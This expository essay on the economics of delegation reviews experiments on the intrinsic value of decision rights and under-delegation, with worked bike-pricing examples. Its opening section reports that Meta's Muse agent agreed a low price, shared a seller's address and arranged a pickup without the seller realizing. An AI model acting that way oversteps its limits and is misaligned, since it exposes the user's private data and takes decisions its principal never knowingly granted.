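# The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights and Under-Delegation to Better-Informed Agents

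## Decision rights, discretion and the benchmark for delegating too little

A decision right is the authority to make a given choice and have others carry it out. People often pass such rights to someone who knows more, as when investors rely on fund managers, patients on doctors, company owners on their staff, and lately some users on AI systems that shop and bargain for them. In the simplest economic models of delegation, a decision right is worth exactly as much as the outcomes it lets its holder bring about. Experiments since the early 2010s suggest that people also value the right itself. Many give up money to keep a decision in their own hands, even when someone better informed would decide better for them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) set out to measure this additional value in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

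Suppose a woman selling a used cargo bike online could let an AI agent haggle with the buyers. The agent has data on what thousands of similar bikes sold for, and it can judge better than she can which price will earn a good return without putting buyers off. She chooses to haggle herself, and on average she ends up with less money.

*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse, an agent of this kind that Meta launched in September 2026, handled one user's Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated and agreed a price with a buyer, shared the seller's address and arranged a pickup, all without the seller realizing that anyone was coming. The seller also said the price was a lowball, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission.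 So the woman with the cargo bike may have good reasons to refuse. Judging whether she delegates too little requires a benchmark for how much she should delegate.

The seller is the principal, who holds the decision at first and may hand it to an agent, a person or machine that acts on her behalf. Discretion is the range of choices the agent may make without asking her. Xie (2026) points out in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* that a seller who hands over pricing can still limit discounts, require a revenue target or forbid the use of certain data. Each of these limits reduces the agent's discretion. The Muse dispute is about discretion in this sense. When Sood wrote, it was unclear whether the agent had overstepped its permissions or had acted on authority that the user had already given.

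A decision right has instrumental value because of the outcomes it lets its holder bring about. Suppose a woman selling a bike haggles with buyers herself instead of leaving it to an agent. Her reasons are instrumental if she knows about a crack in the frame that the agent cannot see, or if she has three more bikes to sell and wants to learn the market. The right's intrinsic value is whatever it is worth to her beyond its instrumental value, such as the satisfaction of having struck the deal herself. The control premium is the money she gives up for this intrinsic value, or that someone would have to pay her to part with it.

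### Information against bias

Whether the seller gains from delegating a decision depends on how much more the agent knows than she does and how far its aims differ from hers. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, trace the case for delegating to better-informed agents to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that decisions belong with the people who know the local circumstances. The argument against delegating is bias, the gap between the choice the agent prefers and the choice that is best for the principal. A financial adviser on commission, for example, leans toward the products that pay it. An AI agent's bias can come from its vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations adopting commercial AI systems inherit value judgements from the vendor's training that they can neither inspect nor renegotiate. A marketplace's own agent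 might, for instance, favour quick sales over good ones.

In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström formally analyzed which set of actions a principal should let a better-informed agent choose from when their preferences differ. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating the decision with asking the agent for a report. He found that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

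Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the simplest case with financial advisers in mind, but it fits the bike just as well. Let θ be the best price for the seller, on a scale from 0 to 1. She knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. If the price she ends up asking is a, she loses (a − θ)², so she loses by asking too much or too little, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent knows θ exactly but aims at θ + b, where b is its bias.

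Suppose the best price lies between $800 and $2,000, and missing it by the full $1,200 would cost her $1,200. Missing it by $240, a fifth of the range, would then cost a twenty-fifth as much, or $48.

If she decides alone, her best guess is the midpoint, $1,400. Her loss is then (½ − θ)², which averages 1/12 (about 0.083) over the whole scale, or $100. If she delegates, the agent asks θ + b and she always loses b². Delegating is therefore better when b² is below 1/12, or b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.29. An agent that overshoots by $240 (b = 0.2) costs her $48, which saves her $52 on average. One that overshoots by more than about $346 does worse than her own guess, even though it knows θ. The same figures hold for an agent that undershoots.

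She could also ask the agent what it knows and then set the price herself. But if she corrected its report for the bias, the agent would gain by exaggerating, so she can rely only on coarse statements. With b = 0.2, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the best price is in the bottom tenth of the range, below $920, or above that. Her expected loss is then about $73, compared with $100 if she decides without advice and $48 if she delegates. Ottaviani shows that in this example full delegation beats advice whenever the advice carries any information.

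That result depends on an agent that distorts its reports to get the decision it prefers. If an AI system reported its estimate truthfully, the principal could keep the decision and lose nothing material except her time. Anyone who claims that a principal delegates too little therefore has to specify what she could have learned while keeping the decision.

The example also assumes that the seller knows b, which Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call unrealistic for AI systems. Because losses are squared, the average bias understates the expected loss from delegating when b is uncertain. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have no bias or to miss by half the range. Its average bias is 0.25, which is below the threshold, but the average of b² is 0.125, an expected loss of $150, so the seller does better on her own. If a seller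 has read about Muse and has reasonable grounds to suspect that her agent might be like this, she is not delegating too little when she refuses.

How much the seller delegates at once also matters. In Herrmann and colleagues' analysis, trusting an agent with any decision at all requires its values to align almost perfectly with the principal's. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment, because the agent's accuracy may make up for it. For example, people hire financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees. The seller's calculation covers only the price. An agent that also decides who gets her address holds another decision right, and a $52 saving on the price doesn't show whether she should delegate that one.

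### Adding a control premium

The seller may also have a control premium, κ, which is the value she places on making the decision herself, in the same units as her losses. If she delegates, she loses b² through a worse price and κ through giving up the decision, so she delegates only if b² + κ is below 1/12.

If κ is 0.05, or $60, delegating to the agent with b = 0.2 costs her $48 plus $60, or $108, against $100 for deciding alone. She therefore keeps the decision and ends up $52 poorer on average than if she had delegated. This κ lowers the largest bias she will tolerate from about 0.29 to about 0.18. She turns down every agent whose bias lies between those figures, even though each would leave her with more money. If κ were above 1/12, she would turn down even a perfectly informed agent with no bias.

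Dessein and Holden use the same inequality for managers in a firm. In their model, an uninformed manager ought to delegate to a worker when σ² ≥ µ², where σ² is the variance of what the worker knows and the manager does not, and µ measures the worker's bias. A manager who enjoys deciding delegates only when σ² ≥ µ² + r. Their r is a little broader than κ because it may include tangible perks of being in charge as well as the pleasure of it. They cite the experiment of Bartling and colleagues, in which the premium averaged 17 percent of the payoffs at stake, as evidence that such a term belongs in the model.

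If the seller can ask the agent for advice, a smaller premium on control is enough to make her keep the decision. With b = 0.2 and no way to consult the agent, she refuses to delegate only if control is worth more than $52 to her. If she can consult it first, deciding for herself costs $73 instead of $100, and any premium above $25 is enough. She also gives up less money by refusing. A principal who places a modest value on control may therefore delegate decisions on which she would otherwise have to guess, but keep those on which she can get advice.

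A principal under-delegates when she keeps a decision even though delegating it would give her a better expected material result, and over-delegates when she hands over a decision even though keeping it would give her the better result. The benchmark in both cases includes money and effort but excludes κ.

The effort of deciding can change whether the seller should delegate. An agent that misses by $360 (b = 0.3) costs her $108, which is $8 more than deciding alone, so letting it set the price looks like over-delegation. But if haggling takes an evening that she would pay $20 to have free, deciding alone costs her $120, and she is right to delegate.

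κ can also be negative. Dessein and Holden allow for this, on the evidence that people prefer to delegate when it shifts responsibility for unpleasant outcomes to somebody else. The model in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* likewise includes a "delegation preference" that may be a cost, because the person gives up control, or a benefit, because she escapes the blame. With κ at −0.05, the seller would put up with any bias below about 0.37. Between 0.29 and 0.37 she over-delegates, and she does so for the same kind of reason that made her under-delegate before: she cares who decides as well as what comes of it.

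### Costly choices and mistaken ones

The term "under-delegation" need not imply criticism. The seller with a control premium of $60 pays $52 to keep control, which she values at $60. If she knows both figures, she is no more mistaken than a traveller who pays extra for a window seat. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, imagine a person who would rather gain $100 through her own efforts than $110 through someone else's.

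In one experiment, participants chose between pairs of shapes for money and could delegate each choice to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. The researchers used one monetary benchmark to count both failures to delegate and failures to keep control. Participants later estimated how accurately they had delegated, and their estimates were close to correct on average. The researchers concluded that people had knowingly paid for control.

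That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. A person can know roughly how many of her choices were costly without knowing which ones, or whether she kept too many decisions or delegated too many. Individuals' estimates were also only loosely correlated with their actual performance (0.38 when participants stood to lose money and 0.27 when they stood to gain it). Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that participants simply failed to notice what their choices cost.

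A refusal can come from error. A seller with no taste for control would still reject the agent with b = 0.2 if she wrongly believed that her own guesses cost her only $40 on average. An onlooker couldn't tell her apart from the seller who happily pays $52 to strike her own deal. Seeing the figures should change the mistaken seller's mind, but would give the other no reason to change hers.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people value choosing for themselves because it usually turns out well. The preference would then work as a rule of thumb that is often sound but sometimes badly wrong. A seller with this habit sincerely prefers to decide, and might still prefer it after seeing the figures, even where choosing for herself no longer turns out well. Whether she is then making a mistake depends on what we think is good for a person, and we can't settle that from her delegation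 choices alone.

It also matters who pays for control. Unlike the seller, who spends her own money, a manager who delegates too little keeps control at the firm's expense. Dessein and Holden count that as an inefficiency even though the manager is doing exactly what she prefers.

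## Experiments in which principals keep authority at a cost

The bike seller's agent already knew the best price, but in a firm somebody usually has to find out what the best choice is. If the manager keeps the decision, a worker who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for that choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Economists have since based several laboratory experiments on the model, and in some of them principals keep authority even though it costs them money.

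### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A company's directors may have the right to reject the chief executive's plan but know too little about it to do anything except approve it. The chief executive then has real authority without formal authority.

In the model, a principal and an agent have to pick one of several projects that look alike at first. One project is best for the principal and earns her B, and another is best for the agent and is worth b to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB, and if hers goes ahead, he gets βb. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two want more similar things. Some of the other projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly.

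Both can put effort into finding out which project is which. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort. Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of effort, her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, and his is Eβb + (1 − E)eb.

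If she delegates, the agent picks his favourite when he is informed and follows her recommendation only when he isn't. She can then expect eαB + (1 − e)EB, and he can expect eb + (1 − e)Eβb.

Delegating makes the agent work harder because his knowledge counts more often. As a subordinate, he benefits from knowing only when the principal doesn't know, so an extra unit of e is worth (1 − E)b to him. With authority, he gets his favourite whenever he knows, instead of the βb he would get if only the principal knew. An extra unit is then worth (1 − βE)b, which is more whenever β is below 1. The principal has less reason to search, since an extra unit of her effort is worth (1 − e)B instead of (1 − αe)B. She therefore saves effort and gets a better-informed agent, but she gets αB instead of B whenever both of them know. The closer α is to 1, the smaller this loss is.

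### The authority-delegation game

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had students in Zurich play a card-game version of this model. In each round, a principal and an agent faced 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, a red one was best for the principal, a blue one was best for the agent, and the other 33 paid nothing.

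Each round, the principal started with the right to pick the card and either kept that right or transferred it to the agent. Both then privately chose how hard to search. An effort of 40 gave a 40 percent chance of learning what all the cards were and cost 4 points, while an effort of 80 cost 16. In nearly all sessions, agents named one effort in case the principal kept the right and another in case she transferred it. Both players also stated how much effort they expected from the other. The player without the right then recommended a card, and the player with the right chose one. Everybody played ten rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Including additional treatments, 504 people took part in 17 sessions.

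Each player's favourite card always paid that player 40 points, but the researchers varied what it paid the other player. In the 35/20 treatment, the blue card paid the principal 35 and the red card paid the agent 20. A principal who cares only about her average earnings should delegate when the blue card pays her 35 and keep the decision when it pays her 20.

The 35/20 treatment shows why. If the principal keeps the decision, in theory she chooses an effort of 45 and her agent 35. She then finds her 40-point card 45 percent of the time, takes the 35-point card the agent recommends 19 percent of the time, and otherwise gets 10 points. After paying about 5 points for her search, she is left with 23.3 on average. If she delegates, the agent's effort rises to 55 and hers falls to 25. She earns slightly less from the cards (27.1 points instead of 28.3), but she is left with more, 25.6 points,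 because her search costs only 1.6.

The table shows how often principals actually delegated and what they earned on average, in points per round.

| Principal's points from the blue card / agent's points from the red card | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's earnings, decision kept | Principal's earnings, decision delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
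| 20/20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35/35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35/20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When the blue card paid the principal 20, two-thirds of those who delegated in one round went back to keeping the decision in the next, so the occasional delegation looks like experimenting. When it paid 35, principals' choices were more consistent from round to round. In the 35/20 treatment, 40 percent of principals never delegated.

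Delegating was much more profitable than theory predicts, because both players' effort depended too strongly on who was in charge. Principals who kept the decision in the 35/20 treatment chose an average effort of 58, when the best reply to what they expected of the agent was 46. Their agents chose zero effort half the time, although an effort of 5 cost only 0.06 points. Other agents searched harder than they should have, so the agents' average effort was close to the best reply but below the level that theory predicts. Principals who kept authority therefore tended to spend too much on their own search and get too little help from their agents.

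In the 35/20 treatment, principals who delegated earned 45 percent more than those who did not. Their agents also earned more, and the pair's combined earnings were 44.7 points instead of 34.3. Because principals chose whether to delegate, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues still find a large loss if they assume that the principals who kept authority would have stopped searching altogether after delegating.

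Principals' pessimism about agents explains little of their refusal to delegate. Fehr and colleagues used each principal's stated beliefs about the agent to calculate what she could have expected to earn by delegating. By this measure, 92 percent of the decisions to keep authority in the 35/20 treatment lowered the principal's expected earnings, as did 68 percent in the 35/35 treatment.

Principals delegated somewhat more with practice. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, the delegation rate rose at first but averaged only 56.5 percent over the last 25 rounds. By then principals had split into a group that delegated 11 percent of the time and a group that delegated 87.5 percent of the time.

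### A dislike of being overruled

Fehr and colleagues think that much of the reluctance to delegate comes from a dislike of being overruled. A principal who has delegated may still search and find the red card, but then see the agent pick the blue one. She earns the same as if she had found nothing and the agent had picked blue. Yet principals who had been overruled in this way were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had found nothing and received the same payoff. They were about as reluctant to delegate as principals who had ended up with the 10-point card because neither player found anything.

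In another treatment, the player without authority could neither search nor recommend a card, so a principal who delegated could not be overruled. Principals delegated 67 percent of the time in this treatment and 41 percent of the time in a similar one where agents could overrule them, even though delegating paid better in the treatment with overruling.

The researchers trace this dislike to regret. Principals searched harder when they were in charge, so a principal who finds the red card after delegating knows she would also have found it if she had kept the decision. Regret could also explain the strange effort choices. A subordinate who doesn't search never learns what she missed, and a person in charge may search too hard because she fears blaming herself later.

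In a working-paper version of the article, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2010) explained the reluctance differently. They reported that loss-averse people, who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, held on to authority more, and they suggested an endowment effect, in which people value something more once they have it. In a later version, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) already used regret to explain the reluctance.

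The published article keeps regret as the main explanation, partly on the evidence of a set of coin flips in which participants could win 6 Swiss francs or lose between 2 and 7. In the treatments where delegating was profitable, principals were 12 percent less likely to delegate for each flip they turned down. But a person might turn down a flip because she fears regret or because she hates losses. The article argues against loss aversion on the grounds that loss-averse people should hesitate to pay for a search that may fail, so loss aversion can't explain why those in charge search too hard. Loss aversion could still explain why principals keep the decision right. An endowment effect also remains possible, because every principal started out with that right.

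### Paying to watch an agent who wants the same thing

*Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2010) tested a different kind of control. In the game, the principal always keeps formal authority but can give the agent real authority by staying ignorant. She can pay 10 points to monitor him, which lets her learn everything he learns and overrule him. The agent sees whether she is monitoring and then decides whether to pay 10 points to learn what the three available projects are worth.

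The researchers ran the game with 170 students in Amsterdam and varied how closely the principal's and agent's interests agreed, using three levels. At the middle level, each player's favourite project paid that player 100 points and the other player 80. Monitoring was worthwhile in this case because it got the principal 100 instead of 80 and the agent still gained by searching. When interests clashed, the principal's favourite project paid the agent only 15. A monitored agent then had no reason to search, so the principal did better not to monitor. When interests agreed fully, one project paid both players 100, and the principal could accept the agent's recommendation.

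Principals monitored 75 percent of the time in the middle case and 19 percent when interests clashed, much as theory predicts. But they also monitored 29 percent of the time when interests agreed fully. In that case, agents searched 99 percent of the time with monitoring and 89 percent without it. An uninformed choice paid 65 points on average instead of 100, so the extra searching was worth about 3.5 points to the principal, while monitoring cost 10.

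In a later set of rounds, principals who didn't monitor saw which project the agent recommended but no longer saw what it would pay. With full agreement, monitoring rose to 54 percent. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign of a preference for control. Principals had little reason to worry, since agents who had searched recommended the best project in all but 2 of 264 cases. Still, a principal who wasn't sure her agent had understood the game might have paid to check.

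Principals were more willing to give up control when keeping it discouraged agents from searching. When interests clashed, monitoring cut the share of agents who searched from 77 to 17 percent, and principals left the agent alone four times out of five. *Monitored by your friends, not your foes* (2014), the published version of the study, reports that biases toward keeping control had a limited effect on overall results. It links the preference for control to loss aversion, the explanation that Fehr and colleagues had dropped.

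### When principals delegate more than predicted

Sloof and von Siemens (2015), in *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, found what seems to be the opposite of under-delegation. In their game only the agent can search, and whenever he does, the principal also learns which project is best for her. If both players care only about their own money, he searches whether or not she delegates, so she should never delegate. Yet across four treatments with 272 participants in total, principals delegated between 39 and 72 percent of the time.

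In most treatments, principals had good reason to delegate. Many agents refused to search if the principal had kept the decision, even though refusing cost them money. In the treatments where a bad project did the agent little harm, about 96 percent of agents searched when they had authority and only about 31 percent when they did not. Principals who delegated earned 11 to 14 points more than the others in three of the four treatments, on earnings of roughly 80. In those three treatments, principals still kept the decision about a third of the time, which is much less under-delegation than in the card game.

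Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, reran the card game's 35/35 and 35/20 treatments with 202 participants in Fribourg. They focused on how hard agents search when the principal keeps the decision, rather than on how often principals delegate. Their agents searched harder than those in the original Zurich experiment, with average effort of 37 compared with 26 in the 35/35 treatment, and 34 compared with 17 in the 35/20 treatment. Their effort was also higher than the best reply to what they expected of the principal. A principal loses less by keeping authority when agents search this hard.

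In *Delegation and motivation*, an experiment with 130 people, Angst and Borowiecki (2013) found that agents did not want principals to delegate to them and saw the decision as rather a burden.

### Other reasons to keep the decision

A principal in the 35/20 treatment who keeps the decision may value being in charge, but she may also doubt that the agent will search. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much they expected the agent to search only after they had chosen, and did not pay them for accurate answers. Principals who wanted to justify keeping control would probably have understated the agent's effort, making their choice look more reasonable than it was. Others may have answered carelessly, and a single number doesn't show how sure a person is. Overconfidence had little scope to affect choices, because participants saw a table of what each chance of success would cost.

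Attitudes to risk also matter, since keeping authority and delegating it carry different risks. At the efforts that theory predicts for the 35/20 treatment, a principal who dislikes risk should delegate. Delegating makes her slightly less likely to end up with the 10-point card, and if she does get it, she has spent less on searching. But the risk she thinks she faces depends on how hard she expects the agent to search and how hard she plans to search herself, and the experimenters controlled neither.

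The principal may also care about the agent's earnings. If she delegates and he finds the blue card, he gets 40 points and she gets 35. A principal who hates earning less than the agent might therefore keep the decision, while a generous one might delegate. Sloof and von Siemens' results suggest that some principals also delegate because they expect agents to resent being denied the decision. Fehr and colleagues tested whether reciprocity or altruism could explain their results on effort, but didn't do the same for delegation.

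A dislike of being overruled is closer to an intrinsic value, because it affects behaviour even when the payoff is the same. But it can't be the whole explanation, because principals still kept the decision a third of the time in the treatment without overruling. This led Fehr and colleagues to ask whether some people simply prefer to be in charge.

Even if a taste for control were the only possible reason for refusing to delegate, a refusal would show that the principal valued the decision at more than the money she expected to lose by keeping it, but not how much more. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues tried to find the exact amount with an auction. Principals and agents bid for the right to pick a project when neither could learn anything about the options, so the right had no instrumental value. Some people bid, but their bids had no consistent relation to their earlier behavior, and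 the researchers concluded that the auction was not a suitable measure. Bartling and colleagues found a way to measure the amount while also removing the influence of beliefs and risk attitudes.

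## Measuring what a decision right is worth in itself

Asking people what control is worth to them would mix the pleasure of deciding with the money they expect to make by it, so Bartling and colleagues worked in two steps. Principals first revealed the level of agent effort at which they were indifferent between delegating a decision and keeping it. They then priced the gambles that keeping and delegating would have given them, with no mention of delegation. If a principal is indifferent between keeping and delegating but values the gamble from delegating more highly, she must get something from keeping the decision that isn't in the gamble.

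### Finding the point of indifference

In each of ten games, a principal and an agent face a project that comes in two versions. One version is better for the principal and the other is better for the agent, except in two games where both versions pay the same. Whoever holds the decision right picks the version and chooses a number up to 100, called effort, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only the holder pays for this effort. In half of the games, it costs 0.01 points times the square of the effort, so an effort of 60 costs 36 points.

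The agent knows nothing that the principal doesn't, and neither has anything to find out. Delegating benefits the principal because the agent then pays for the effort, but she risks him choosing too little of it or picking the version she likes less.

The table gives the principal's payoffs in the first five games. A failed project always pays her 100 points. The last two columns are for a principal who cares only about her average earnings.

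| Game | Her version succeeds | Agent's version succeeds | Her best effort | Agent's effort at which delegating pays her the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 190 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 280 | 235 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 220 | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 260 | 260 | 80 | 40 |

In Game 1, for example, an effort of 60 earns the principal 136 points on average: the 100 she gets in any case, plus a 60 percent chance of 120 more, minus 36 for the effort. If the agent decides and picks his own version, she gets 100 points plus 0.9 for every unit of his effort, which also comes to 136 when his effort is 40.

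The principal states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent have the decision right. The agent enters the effort he would choose, and he gets the right only if that effort meets her minimum. Both also state which version they would pick, before they know who will hold the right. Each principal is paired with a different agent in every game.

The principal does best to state the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, because stating any other number can hurt her but never help her, whatever she believes about the agent. Suppose that effort is 40. If she demands 55 and the agent has chosen 50, she keeps a decision she would rather have delegated. If she demands 25 and he has chosen 30, she loses a decision she would rather have kept.

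In Fehr and colleagues' authority game, by contrast, a principal might keep the decision simply because she expected the agent to put in little effort.

A principal who enjoys being in charge will demand more effort from the agent before she gives up the decision. But a high requirement alone doesn't prove that she enjoys being in charge. She may like the risk of running the project herself or begrudge the agent his earnings. To remove these influences, the researchers needed to know what the outcomes of keeping the decision and delegating it were worth to her when no delegation was involved.

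### Pricing the two lotteries

Once the principal has stated the effort she requires from the agent, keeping the decision and delegating it each amount to a lottery. Bartling and colleagues call the first the control lottery, and her own choice of version and her own effort determine what it pays. The delegation lottery is what she gets if the agent picks the version he prefers and makes exactly the effort she required.

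In the paper's example from Game 1, the principal chooses an effort of 50 for herself, which would cost her 25 points, and requires at least 40 from the agent. The control lottery therefore pays her 195 points if the project succeeds and 75 if it fails, with equal probability. The delegation lottery gives her a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100. On average, she would get 135 points from the control lottery and 136 from the delegation lottery. The control lottery is riskier, however, because she pays for her effort even if the project fails.

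Later in the experiment, she sees both lotteries again, mixed in random order with the pairs from the other nine games. For each lottery, she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of it. If she dislikes risk, this amount is below the lottery's average payoff. For example, she might accept a sure 125 points in place of the control lottery, which pays 135 on average.

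To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The computer draws a random sum between the lottery's lowest and highest payoffs. If the sum is at least as large as her stated certainty equivalent, she receives it. Otherwise she plays the lottery. Her answer affects whether she receives the sum but not how large it is.

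Suppose the control lottery is worth 125 points to her. If she claims a value of 140 and the computer draws 130, she has to play a lottery worth 125 when she could have had 130 points. If she claims a value of 110 and the computer draws 115, she receives 115 points and gives up a lottery worth 125. The false claim makes no difference when the draw falls outside the gap between her claim and the true value.

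Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received. In the Game 1 example, that participant gets 190 or 100 points from the control lottery and 204 or 84 from the delegation lottery. A principal who is generous or envious toward the agent can therefore be equally so toward this participant when she values the lotteries. If she receives the sure sum, the other participant gets the payment for a failed project, whichever lottery she was valuing.

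The control premium follows from the two certainty equivalents. Let C be the certainty equivalent of the control lottery and D that of the delegation lottery. Let v(control) and v(delegation) be what keeping the decision and giving it up are worth to her apart from the payoffs. At the requirement she has stated, she is indifferent, so

C + v(control) = D + v(delegation),

and therefore

v(control) − v(delegation) = D − C.

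The left side is the intrinsic value of the decision right, and the right side contains two numbers she stated herself. If she prices the control lottery at 120 points and the delegation lottery at 132, her control premium is 12 points, or 10 percent of the control lottery's value to her. If she didn't care who decided, the two prices would be the same, however much she disliked risk.

Because the premium is a difference, it doesn't show whether the principal enjoys being in charge or dislikes handing the decision to someone else. Its measurement also assumes that she expects the agent to pick his own version. If she thought he might pick hers, delegating would look better to her than the lottery she later prices, and she would set a lower requirement. The measured premium would then be too small, which would understate the researchers' main finding.

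### A premium in all ten games

Bartling and colleagues report that the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average. This premium was positive for 83 percent of the principals, and the average premium was positive in all ten games.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software. Their 60 individual principals had an average premium of 17.0 percent. A replication in France and Japan also found a positive premium. The result is therefore not a fluke of one group of participants, although a flaw in the method would recur in any close replication.

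Games 6 to 10 repeat the first five with all payoffs and effort costs doubled, and the premium in points roughly doubled as well. If principals simply got a small fixed pleasure from being in charge, the premium should have stayed the same in points and halved as a percentage. Bartling and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the premium would also matter for decisions outside the laboratory. The result gives this some support, but even the doubled stakes were small compared with those of a house sale or a merger. A principal who always misprices one kind of lottery by the same percentage would also show a premium that doubles with the stakes.

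Bartling and colleagues also found a larger premium when the interests of principal and agent were better aligned. In Game 4, a successful project adds 120 points to the principal's payoff if it is her version and 60 if it is the agent's, so she loses half the gain when he picks. In Game 1 she loses a quarter, and in Game 5 she loses nothing.

This is surprising because people seem to have more reason to keep a decision when the other person wants something different. The money the principal loses when the agent picks his own version is already part of the price of the delegation lottery, so it shouldn't raise the premium. But she might resent having his preference imposed on her. That resentment should be strongest when the two disagree, and in Game 5 they have no reason to disagree about the version.

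If the finding is right, choosing an agent who shares the principal's aims removes a material reason to keep the decision, but the principal will still value keeping it for its own sake. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues saw something similar when principals paid to monitor agents whose interests matched their own. However, Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, points out that in their auction of a useless decision right, people offered more when interests were less aligned. They judged the auction unsuitable as a measure, so it is weak evidence against the finding, but the effect of alignment is still less certain than the existence of a premium.

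### How much of the gap is a taste for control

The 16.7 percent figure compares certainty equivalents. In expected payoffs, the delegation lotteries were only 7.1 percent better than the control lotteries. In Game 1, a 7.1 percent gap would mean that a principal who chose her best effort demanded an effort of about 51 from the agent, when 40 would have given her the same average earnings as keeping control.

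The rest of the 16.7 percent comes from how principals priced risk. A principal who keeps the decision has to pay for her effort even if the project fails, so people who dislike risk will value the control lottery less. If principals priced the lotteries accurately, the larger figure is the right measure of what control was worth to them, because they gave up safety as well as money. But the smaller figure is more relevant to under-delegation, which concerns expected material results, and it doesn't depend on the prices that principals stated later.

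Both percentages may make the premium seem smaller than it is, because the certainty equivalent of the control lottery includes much of the 100 or 200 points that a principal could have had without any effort. Suppose she values the control lottery in Game 1 at 125 points. A premium of 16.7 percent is then about 21 points, but running the project is worth only 25 points more to her than the 100 she would get from a failed project with no effort.

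The method also assumes that every requirement marks a point of indifference, but 15.8 percent of the requirements were at the lowest possible level. A principal who sets the lowest requirement accepts an agent who makes practically no effort, and she might have accepted even worse terms if the game had allowed it. If so, control was worth less to her than the measured premium.

Other principals may have misunderstood the game. One who thought that agents generally work hard might enter the lowest number to make sure of delegating, without noticing that a higher requirement would protect her from lazy agents. Her delegation lottery in Game 1 would then be worth about 100 points, which would make the control lottery look better by comparison and lower the measured premium. Requirements at the lowest level therefore make the average less precise, but they are unlikely to explain the positive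 result.

Careless pricing could have raised the premium. The computer drew its sums from the range between a lottery's lowest and highest payoffs, and a participant who was unsure of her certainty equivalent might have named a figure near the middle. Suppose a principal in Game 1 chooses an effort of 60, requires 40 from the agent and has no taste for control. Her control lottery pays 184 or 64 points, with a midpoint of 124, and her delegation lottery pays 190 or 100, with a midpoint of 145. If she answers with the midpoints, she will appear to have a premium of 17 percent.

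Midpoint answers would also reproduce the effect of alignment. For principals who choose their best effort and the matching requirement, the premium would be about 5 percent in Game 4, where interests differ most, and 55 percent in Game 5, where they agree. The premium in points would also double when the stakes doubled.

Game 3 offers some evidence against carelessness as the explanation. Its midpoints are 124 for the control lottery and 120 for the delegation lottery, so careless answers would produce a slightly negative premium, but the measured premium was positive. This evidence isn't decisive, because a principal who chose an effort of 50 instead of 40 would lower the midpoint of her control lottery to 115, and careless answers would then produce a positive premium. Carelessness could well have inflated the average premium, and we would need data on how carefully each principal answered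 to know by how much.

Buffat and colleagues' results for teams give some reason to take the problem seriously. They had 30 pairs act as principals, and each pair could chat and had to agree on every answer. The pairs' average premium was 17.6 percent, almost the same as that of individuals. But it averaged 8.6 percent in the 21 pairs where both members were content with how they had reached decisions, and 38.7 percent in the nine pairs where somebody had felt excluded or had given up.

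Buffat and colleagues conclude that conflict within a team greatly increases the intrinsic value of decision rights. But pairs who worked badly together may also have answered less carefully. A third of their members confirmed their proposal for the agent's minimum effort before discussing it, compared with about a tenth in the other pairs. The 8.6 percent may be closer to what people really feel about control if careful discussion removes mistakes, but we may not learn much about individuals from it if discussion changes what people want. One of the groups had only nine pairs, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

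### Loss aversion and the illusion of control

Risk attitudes and concern for the agent's earnings affect both a principal's requirement and her prices, but other influences, such as loss aversion, could affect only the requirement. Every principal starts out with the decision right, so handing it over may feel like a loss. A loss-averse principal might demand extra effort from the agent as compensation, but she would have no such reason to put a higher price on the delegation lottery, where she gives nothing up. The researchers therefore measured loss aversion in a separate task and found no correlation with the premium.

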